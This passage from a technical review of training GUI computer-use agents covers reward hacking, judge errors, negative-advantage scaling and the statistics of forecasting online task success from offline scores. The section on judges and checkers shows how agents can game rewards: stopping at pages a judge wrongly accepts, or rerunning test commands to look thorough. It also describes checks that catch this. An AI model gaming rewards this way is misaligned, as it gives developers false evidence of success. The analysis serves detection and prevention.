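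| | $R_{\text{new}}$ at iteration 100 (%) | $R_{\text{new}}$ at iteration 300 (%) | Change in first bracket | Change in second bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure overfitting | 66 | 60 | +12 | 0 |
| Pure reward hacking | 66 | 72 | 0 | +12 |

The second bracket starts out negative because people accept valid actions that the reward program doesn't credit, so only its change matters. Measuring $R_{\text{new}}$ takes no annotators, because the program already exists and needs only recordings kept out of training. People have to judge actions from just two checkpoints, perhaps a few hundred from each.

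Two further training runs without a penalty could directly test what causes the decline. The first would use fresh screens throughout, so that no step repeats. If the decline disappears, repetition of the data caused it. The second would keep the same screens but accept several valid actions on each. If that prevents the decline, accepting only one answer caused it. Both runs would have to keep the same mix of apps and action types, because a different mix could change the scores by itself.

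### Why grounding stays stable

Yang and colleagues' grounding runs showed no such decline, even without a penalty. They attribute this to the task, which has one step and one correct answer.

The contrast between the grounding and navigation runs also suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation, because both used 40,000 examples. But the grounding runs used Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the navigation runs used the older Qwen2.5-VL. Yang and colleagues say that Qwen3 has had heavier training after its initial stage, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning. It may therefore be harder to destabilise. A navigation run on Qwen3-VL without a penalty would show how much of the stability comes from the model.

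Other developers' choices are consistent with the task-based explanation. Yang and colleagues name four methods that drop the penalty. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are general methods for language models and stabilise training in other ways, such as through different clipping and sampling rules. GUI-G1 and GTA1 are for GUI grounding. None of the four is evidence that dropping the penalty is safe for tasks with many steps.

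Reward and scores can also diverge when training mixes grounding and navigation data. Yang and colleagues added 20,000 grounding examples to their 40,000 navigation steps.

| Test | 4B, navigation only (%) | 4B, mixed (%) | 8B, navigation only (%) | 8B, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 (grounding) | 92.3 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding) | 54.3 | 61.4 | 54.1 | 59.9 |
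| Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| AndroidControl-v2, high-level | 59.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| AndroidControl-v2, low-level | 87.7 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 86.4 |

Grounding improved for both models, while five of the six navigation scores fell. In such a run, the grounding examples could raise the average reward even as navigation gets worse. This would be neither reward hacking nor overfitting, and a developer could detect it by logging the reward separately for each kind of data.

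### Weaker punishment for mismatches

If punishing valid alternatives causes the decline, softening the punishment should help. To soften it, Yang and colleagues multiply negative advantages by $\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat{p},\ 1)$, a method they call success-adaptive negative gradient scaling. With their settings for the 4-billion-parameter model, when one of eight sampled actions matches, the advantage of each mismatch changes from −0.38 to −0.26 and the advantage of the match stays the same.

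The size of the method's effect depends on $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$, which Yang and colleagues set separately for each model. If all eight answers are well formed, these settings give the following values.

| Model | $\lambda_0$ | $\kappa$ | Groups in which the scaling has any effect | $\lambda$ in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.9 | 0.5 | One match in eight | 0.96 |
| 4B | 0.5 | 1.5 | One or two matches | 0.69 or 0.88 |
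| 7B | 1.4 | −0.5 | Seven matches | 0.96 |
| 8B | 0.5 | 2.0 | One match | 0.75 |

For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the method is almost the same as ordinary GRPO because it weakens the punishment by only 4%, and only in one kind of group. Any benefit must come mainly from the other two models.

The 4-billion-parameter model completed four more AndroidWorld tasks, raising its success rate from 39.1% to 42.6%. Its average success over four runs on WebArena-Lite-v2 rose less, from 22.2% to 24.4%, while its low-level score on AndroidControl-v2 fell by 1.3 points. Neither online gain is large enough to rule out chance.

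A second experiment makes the idea look less promising. Yang and colleagues multiplied all negative advantages by a constant on the 3-billion-parameter model. The agent completed 22 AndroidWorld tasks with a factor of 0.75 and 23 with a factor of 0.9, compared with 29 for what they present as the adaptive version. They conclude that the scaling has to adapt to the screen. But the adaptive version hardly scales the advantages at this model size. Its seven scores are also identical to those of the run with a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the earlier sweep, and Yang and colleagues say they used plain GRPO with a KL penalty in experiments unrelated to the scaling. In effect, they compared reduced negative advantages with unreduced ones, and the agent did better with the unreduced ones.

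Yang and colleagues acknowledge that negative advantages also stabilise training and delay collapse. All these comparisons keep the KL penalty. A run with the scaling but without the penalty would be more informative, because it would show whether weakening the negative advantages is enough to prevent the decline.

### Judges and checkers as rewards

Online training rewards the outcome of a task, so a valid alternative route no longer counts as a mistake. But an agent may find outcomes that the judge or checker wrongly accepts. Hu and colleagues include web addresses, form states and judges' verdicts among the possible sources of reward, and caution that such rewards may be incomplete or open to gaming.

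A judge that makes mistakes at random does limited harm. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of real successes and a share $b$ of failures, regardless of what the failures look like. An agent with success rate $s$ then receives an average reward of $b + (a-b)s$, as in the earlier formula for judged scores. As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, the agent can raise this average only by succeeding more often, so the noise slows learning but does not change its direction.

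Hacking becomes possible when the judge accepts one kind of failure unusually often. For example, an agent might learn to stop at a page that resembles an order confirmation. If the judge accepts this failure with probability $b'$, stopping there yields a higher average reward than attempting the task whenever $b' > b + (a-b)s$. With $a = 0.86$ and $b = 0.14$, an agent that completes 20% of its tasks receives an average reward of 0.28, so a trick that the judge accepts 30% of the time yields more. For an agent that completes 80% of its tasks, the judge would have to accept the trick about 72% of the time before it yielded more. Hacking is therefore easiest for weak agents and on hard tasks, which are also where developers most want the extra training.

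*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating a judge's verdicts as the truth can bias learning and destabilise training, and proposes correcting the reward for the judge's errors. The simplest method, applying the earlier correction for judged scores to each verdict, would have almost no effect in GRPO, because comparing rewards within a group cancels any such rescaling. A correction for GRPO has to treat some attempts differently from others, for instance by giving less weight to low-confidence verdicts.

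Tool-using agents can also earn reward they don't deserve. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a training setup in which a model judges, among other things, whether an agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and tested the result. The agent can score well by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore adds programmed checks for such patterns, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing. The agent loses a point for a violation and earns nothing for clean behaviour, so it cannot collect reward from the checks themselves. A similar check would be needed for a GUI agent that opens and closes the same menu to look thorough.

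Checkers written as programs tend instead to reject attempts that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every attempt that the scripts passed was a real success. Among the rejected attempts, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35, with 34 in common. In one such attempt, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg" and a few other variants.

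An agent can't gain reward when a script wrongly rejects its work, but training on these scripts would teach it to use the programmer's preferred file name. This is another case of partial verifiability, this time for the whole task.

Training on a judge's verdicts can work despite these risks. *ZeroGUI* (2025) used vision-language models to generate both the tasks and the rewards, and reports relative improvements of 63% and 14% for two 7-billion-parameter agents. But the choice of judge matters. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) had experts check two judging methods' verdicts on agents' attempts, then built its reward on the three-stage WebJudge rather than ZeroGUI's voting method. Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for some of the checks in WebArena-Lite-v2 because GPT-4o had marked failed attempts as successful.

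An audit before training is not enough, because the agent's failures change as it learns. The OSWorld-Verified scripts had no false positives for an agent that, as far as the audit reports, had not trained against them, but thousands of rewarded attempts might uncover a false positive. If a judge accepts 14% of failures at the start and 40% after 500 training steps, the agent has probably learned to produce failures that the judge accepts. A developer can measure this change by having people review a sample of failed attempts from early and late checkpoints, without telling them which checkpoint each attempt came from.

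## How precisely online success can be forecast from offline scores

A developer can detect a collapse just by seeing a score drop, but a forecast requires a number with a margin of error. The published correlations between offline scores and online success don't include one. The intervals and refitted lines below were calculated from published scores and do not appear in the papers.

### How certain the checkpoint correlations are

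The p-values that Yang and colleagues report imply roughly how many checkpoints lie behind their correlations of 0.89 with a KL penalty and 0.63 without one. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent points, the test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

and $t$ and $n$ together determine the p-value. With $r = 0.63$ and $n = 14$, $t$ is 2.81 and the p-value about 0.016, close to the reported 0.015. The two rank correlations also fit 14 checkpoints per group, or about seven per training run if both model sizes contributed equally.

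Fisher's transformation turns a correlation into a quantity with a nearly normal error:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives these intervals for $n = 14$.

| Checkpoints | Reported correlation | Calculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
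| Without KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.87 |

The correlation is probably positive in both groups, but the evidence that it is higher with the penalty is weak. If the penalty made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time, or 17% for the rank correlations. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 37 independent checkpoints per group.

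The checkpoints are not independent either. Each one is the previous one plus some training, so a checkpoint that does unusually well is likely to have neighbours that do well too. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the score one checkpoint earlier, both offline ($a$) and online ($b$). A common approximation for the effective number of points is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab},$$

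which reduces 14 checkpoints to about eight. The intervals then widen to 0.52 to 0.98 with the penalty and −0.10 to 0.92 without it.

A shared trend can also produce a high correlation. While an agent is still improving, anything that rises during training will correlate with online success, including the number of training steps. An offline score is useful only if it predicts better than the step count does. One way to check is to see whether the agent usually completes more tasks when its offline score rises from one checkpoint to the next.

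### How pooling raises a correlation

Both of Yang and colleagues' groups combine models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The following invented scores show what this can do.

| Model | Offline scores of three checkpoints (%) | Online success rates (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50, 52, 54 | 20, 24, 20 | 0 |
| 7B | 58, 60, 62 | 28, 32, 28 | 0 |
| Both | All six | All six | 0.84 |

Within each model, the offline score does not help choose a checkpoint. The pooled correlation is high only because the larger model does better on both tests. The effect in the real data is probably smaller, since the finished 7-billion-parameter agent leads the smaller one by only two points offline and 4.4 points online.

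Pooling different stages of training has a similar effect, which we can check using published scores. Yang and colleagues report offline and online results for sixteen versions of their 3-billion-parameter model, from the untrained model to agents trained with various settings. Eight of these were trained with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning when they act. The table shows the R squared between each offline measure and AndroidWorld success, calculated from those scores.

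| Offline measure | All sixteen versions | The eight versions after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl-v2, high-level, one answer | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| AndroidControl-v2, high-level, any of four | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| AndroidControl-v2, low-level, one answer | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| AndroidControl-v2, low-level, any of four | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2, one answer | 0.69 | 0.36 |
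| Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2, any of four | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Across all sixteen versions, the high-level score accounts for 80% of the variation in online success. Most of that comes from the difference between versions with and without reinforcement learning, which developers have little need to forecast. Among the eight versions a developer might choose between, the score accounts for 15% of the variation.

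The low-level score does better, but its figure drops from 0.52 to 0.37 without the one version that scored lowest on both tests.

### The noise ceiling

The eight versions differ so little online that even a perfect offline measure might have failed to predict their results. Their AndroidWorld success rates have a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If all eight were equally good and each faced its own random sample of 115 tasks, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points.

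This is an extreme case of a general limit. An observed online score is the true success rate plus noise, and no offline measure can predict the noise. If the true success rates of the candidates have variance $\sigma^2$ and the noise has variance $v$, the highest R squared one can expect is

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v}, \qquad v = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\ \text{for one run of } n \text{ tasks.}$$

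For agents that complete about 30% of 115 tasks, the square root of this limit gives the following ceilings on the correlation.

| Standard deviation of true success rates | Ceiling with one run | Ceiling with the mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 points | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |

A study of a few agents can exceed the ceiling by luck. The ceiling is also too low for predicting how agents do on exactly these tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds no noise. If an agent always gets the same result on 75 of the 115 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40, its score varies by about 2.7 points between runs, whereas the formula gives 4.3.

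Yang and colleagues' correlation of 0.89 is surprisingly high by this standard. Their 3-billion-parameter model completed 13.0% of AndroidWorld tasks before reinforcement learning, and the finished 7-billion-parameter agent completed 29.6%. If the checkpoints' true success rates were spread evenly over that range, the ceiling for single runs would be about 0.79. The true rates may have been more spread out, or the noise smaller, than this calculation assumes. The reported correlation may also be high partly by chance, since 0.79 is well within its interval.

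Noise in the offline score lowers the correlation further. A score of 55% on the 398 steps of AndroidControl-v2 has a standard error of 2.5 points. Using the same steps for every checkpoint removes only part of this noise from comparisons.

The spread of the candidates' offline scores affects the correlation even when the forecast error stays the same. Suppose online success rises one point for each offline point, with a typical error of four points. The correlation is 0.89 if the offline scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, but only 0.45 if the standard deviation is 2 points. A developer who wants to know how far off a forecast may be should therefore look at the error in percentage points rather than the correlation.

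### Refitting SOP

The main results of Lu and colleagues contain eleven rows with both SOP and AndroidWorld scores. The best straight line through them is

$$\text{AndroidWorld} = 5.9 + 1.10 \times \text{SOP}.$$

The regression line has an R squared of 0.57, far below the published 0.934, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.87. It predicts that a new agent with an SOP score of 20 will complete 28% of AndroidWorld tasks, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 14% to 42%. With an R squared of 0.934 and the same spread of agents, that interval would have been about 23% to 33%.

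The published R squared of 0.934 comes from an unnamed selection of agents, and the value depends heavily on which agents are included. Leaving out OS-Genesis-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B raises it to 0.85. Using only five agents (OS-Atlas-7B, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, UI-TARS-7B, UI-S1-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Lu and colleagues' prompt) gives 0.97, so a reasonable-looking selection could easily produce 0.934. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could legitimately be omitted because Lu and colleagues report no ordinary offline score for it.

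Every row except Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the other prompt has SOP scores, ordinary offline scores and results on all four online tests. These nine rows allow a fair comparison of the two predictors, and the next table gives the recalculated R squared for each.

| Online test | SOP | Ordinary offline score, AndroidControl high-level |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| AITW-Gen | 0.83 | 0.48 |
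| AITW-Web | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| MiniWob++ | 0.75 | 0.42 |

SOP predicts better on every test, including the simple web pages of MiniWob++, which look nothing like the recorded phone tasks. So the evidence for SOP is stronger than the refit on AndroidWorld suggests, though the published 0.934 overstates it. However, the nine rows are not independent agents, since five are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the two with the highest SOP scores are the ones Lu and colleagues trained on their own histories.

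Noise again limits how accurate any predictor could be. If each AndroidWorld score in the eleven rows came from a single run, chance would account for about 22% of the variation in success, so a predictor could explain at most about 78%. If each score were the mean of three runs, the limit would be about 93%. Lu and colleagues may have averaged several runs, since many of their AndroidWorld scores, such as 34.0%, do not correspond to a whole number of the 116 tasks.

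Differences between laboratories can matter even more. Using the lower AndroidWorld score that *Don't Act Blindly* reports for UI-S1-7B reduces R squared across the eleven rows from 0.57 to 0.35.

### From comparing models to choosing a checkpoint

A developer choosing a checkpoint has to judge smaller differences than those described by a line fitted across many agents. Lu and colleagues came closer to this situation in their experiments with patches, where they trained 30 versions of one model, varying the amount of training data, the number of patches and the reasoning that came with the patches. Across these versions, SOP and AndroidWorld success have a recalculated R squared of 0.76, and the typical error of the line is only two points. The relation also holds among the ten versions trained on each amount of data, with an R squared between 0.69 and 0.90. This is the best evidence that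 SOP can help a developer choose between versions of one model.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the fitted lines give a rough probability that the agent with the higher SOP score also scores higher on AndroidWorld.

| Lead in SOP | Among the 30 versions of one model | Among the eleven agents in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 58% | 52% |
| 2 points | 91% | 61% |

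In either case, a lead of 0.3 points identifies the better version only slightly more often than chance. Among the 30 versions, the one with unlimited patches and another model's reasoning has an SOP score 0.3 points higher than the one trained without patches, but its AndroidWorld success is six points lower. Both miss the fitted line by at least three points, in opposite directions. The line may fit poorly here because the first version learned from another model's reasoning, whereas most of the 30 did not.

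Changing the model's size can cause a larger error. Before and after semi-online training, the 7-billion-parameter model had SOP scores of 13.0 and 23.3 and AndroidWorld success rates of 14.9% and 30.4%. A line through these two points predicts a 16% success rate for the 32-billion-parameter model without this training, whose SOP score is 14.0, but its actual rate was 28.3%. Larger models may be better at recovering from mistakes, which SOP does not measure. A developer who moves to another base model has to fit the line again.

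### Cheaper tests in 2026 papers

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) offers a second test of the idea behind SOP. Its semi-online evaluation, SOEval, also uses the agent's own history. The paper compares six models' SOEval and ordinary offline scores with their success on AndroidWorld.

| Model | AndroidWorld (%) | SOEval, matching steps (%) | Ordinary offline score (%) |
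|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.0 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |

The reported R squared for predicting online success is 0.62 with SOEval and 0.48 with the ordinary score. SOEval's advantage depends on the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without it, the recalculated figures are 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for the ordinary score. Six models are also too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for SOEval's correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.98.

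The top three models' SOEval scores differ by up to nine points, but their AndroidWorld scores are within about a point of each other, so their order on AndroidWorld may be due to chance. Several of the AndroidWorld scores also match those in other developers' reports, so the six models may not have been tested with the same prompt and software.

*Don't Act Blindly* scores agents in a simulation where a wrong action leaves the screen unchanged. Across the paper's six models, this score correlates slightly more strongly with AndroidWorld success than the ordinary offline score does, with a recalculated R squared of 0.74 compared with 0.64. The 95% interval for the simulation score's correlation is 0.15 to 0.98.

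None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model. The models in the SOEval comparison all have open weights, and *Don't Act Blindly* tests GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash offline but gives no AndroidWorld results for them. The eleven models that Ning and colleagues did not train include commercial ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rank correlation there was only 0.30. A line fitted to small open models may not hold for much stronger systems, since the 32-billion-parameter example shows that such a line can be far off even within one model family.

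### Off-policy evaluation

A developer who has records of one agent's attempts might hope to calculate how another agent would have done. Off-policy evaluation attempts this by giving more weight to attempts that the new agent would have been more likely to make. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the records and $\pi$ the new one, and let $R_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise. The basic estimate from $N$ attempts is

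$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

Suppose a one-step task succeeds if the agent taps "Save" and fails if it taps "Cancel". The old agent chose each button half the time, so 50 of its 100 attempts succeeded. The new agent taps "Save" with probability 0.8. Each recorded success therefore gets a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and the new agent's estimated success rate is $50 \times 1.6 / 100 = 80\%$, which is correct. Unlike an offline score, importance sampling uses the actual outcomes of whole attempts, so a valid alternative route counts as a success if the old agent ever took it.

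This calculation isn't possible with the usual recordings for GUI agents, because nobody knows how likely the human annotator was to tap each button. A model could be trained to estimate these probabilities, but its errors multiply across steps. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a ten-step attempt is 2.6 times what it should be.

Demonstrations are also mostly successful, which is a problem when practitioners divide the importance-sampling estimate by the average weight, as they often do to make it more stable. If every recorded attempt succeeded, the divided estimate gives every agent a success rate of 100%. The undivided estimate still estimates the new agent's success relative to the demonstrators', but only if the probabilities are right and every route by which the new agent succeeds could have appeared in the recordings.

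On long tasks, a few attempts get nearly all the weight. The next table shows roughly how many equally weighted attempts 1,000 recorded ones are equivalent to, for two assumed changes in how often the agent picks the first of two actions at each step.

| Steps per task | From 50% to 80% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 215 | 872 |
| 10 | 46 | 760 |
| 20 | 2 | 578 |

The last column suggests that the method could work for nearby checkpoints of one run, because their action probabilities may be similar. A developer can record the first checkpoint's action probabilities while running it online, and its attempts could then help evaluate the next checkpoint.

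Two features of current agents make this harder. Yang and colleagues evaluate their agents at temperature zero, so each agent always gives its most likely output and never tries alternatives that a later checkpoint might choose. The first checkpoint would therefore have to act with some randomness. The agents also write about 200 tokens of reasoning before each action. The probability of an action depends on that reasoning, so the ratio for a single step covers hundreds of token choices. Sampling several lines of reasoning for each screen and averaging the action probabilities would reduce this problem but require more computation.

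### A forecasting procedure

For now, the more practical method is to test some checkpoints online and use them to calibrate an offline measure.

1. **Fix the target.** The forecast should refer to one online test with a fixed prompt, surrounding software, step limit and number of runs. A change in any of these can shift every online score and make the old line useless.
2. **Clean the offline test.** People check the labels and add other valid actions where they can. *ElderBench* does part of this automatically by merging several recordings of each task, and its scoring accepts clicks within 50 pixels and small differences in typed text.
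3. **Choose the offline measures in advance.** Useful candidates are the step score with several accepted actions, SOP and a test that lets the agent retry. With only eight checkpoints, the regression should use a single measure or a fixed average of several. If a developer tries six unrelated measures on eight independent checkpoints and keeps the best, there is about a one in four chance that it will look statistically significant.
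4. **Run some checkpoints online.** They should cover the whole range of offline scores over which the developer wants forecasts, and each needs several runs.
5. **Fit a line and calculate prediction intervals.** For a new checkpoint with offline score $x_0$ and forecast $\hat{y}_0$, the interval is
$$\hat{y}_0 \pm t^*\, s\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}},$$
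where $s$ is the typical error of the line, $\bar{x}$ the mean offline score and $t^*$ a multiplier for the chosen confidence level. The interval widens as $x_0$ moves away from the checkpoints used for the fit.
6. **Check the line on a different training run.** Holding out random checkpoints from the same run is too easy a test, because each one has near-identical neighbours in the fit.
7. **Watch for warning signs.** These are falling entropy, a falling any-of-four score and a growing KL divergence from the reference model. If any of them leaves the range covered by the calibration checkpoints, the developer should test the new checkpoint online instead of trusting the line.

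The warning signs are reasons to test, not proof of failure, since entropy also falls when a model becomes rightly confident.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has eight calibration checkpoints from one training run and tests each checkpoint three times on 115 AndroidWorld tasks. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Calibration checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
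| Offline score (%) | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| Online success rate (%) | 17 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 23 | 30 | 27 | 32 |

The mean offline score is 53% and the mean online success rate 24.5%. The fitted line is

$$\hat{y} = 24.5 + 0.95\,(x - 53),$$

with an R squared of 0.80 and a typical error $s$ of 2.5 points. For eight checkpoints and a 95% interval, $t^*$ is 2.45. During calibration, the any-of-four score stayed between 62 and 70%, entropy between 0.6 and 0.9, and the KL divergence from the reference model below 0.05.

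The developer then checks the line on three checkpoints from a second run.

| Checkpoint | Offline score (%) | Forecast and 95% interval (%) | Any of four (%) | Entropy | KL divergence | Measured online success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 26.4 (19.8 to 33.0) | 66 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 25 |
| B | 57 | 28.3 (21.5 to 35.1) | 67 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 30 |
| C | 59 | 30.2 (23.1 to 37.3) | 60 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 21 |

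The forecasts for A and B are within two points of the measured results. Checkpoint C has the highest offline score but completes the fewest tasks, and its result falls below the forecast interval. All three warning signs for C were already outside their calibration range. A developer following the procedure would therefore have tested C online and chosen B, rather than choosing C based on its offline score alone.

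Even for B, the interval is almost 14 points wide. A forecast this imprecise can separate an agent that completes 28% of its tasks from one that completes 45%, but not from one that completes 32%. A better offline measure would hardly narrow the interval, because with three runs of 115 tasks, chance alone would produce about 5.4 of the 6.3 squared points of residual variance. More online runs per checkpoint would narrow it much more.

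Testing eleven checkpoints three times each for calibration takes about ten and a half days on one device, or a day and a half with the speedup that Gu and colleagues achieved with 16 emulated phones. Testing all thirty checkpoints of a run directly would take about four days with the same equipment. Calibration would then save only about two and a half days on a single run, so a developer with that equipment may prefer to test every checkpoint. Calibration is more useful when the same line remains accurate for several later runs, and a few online tests in each new run are enough to check that it does.
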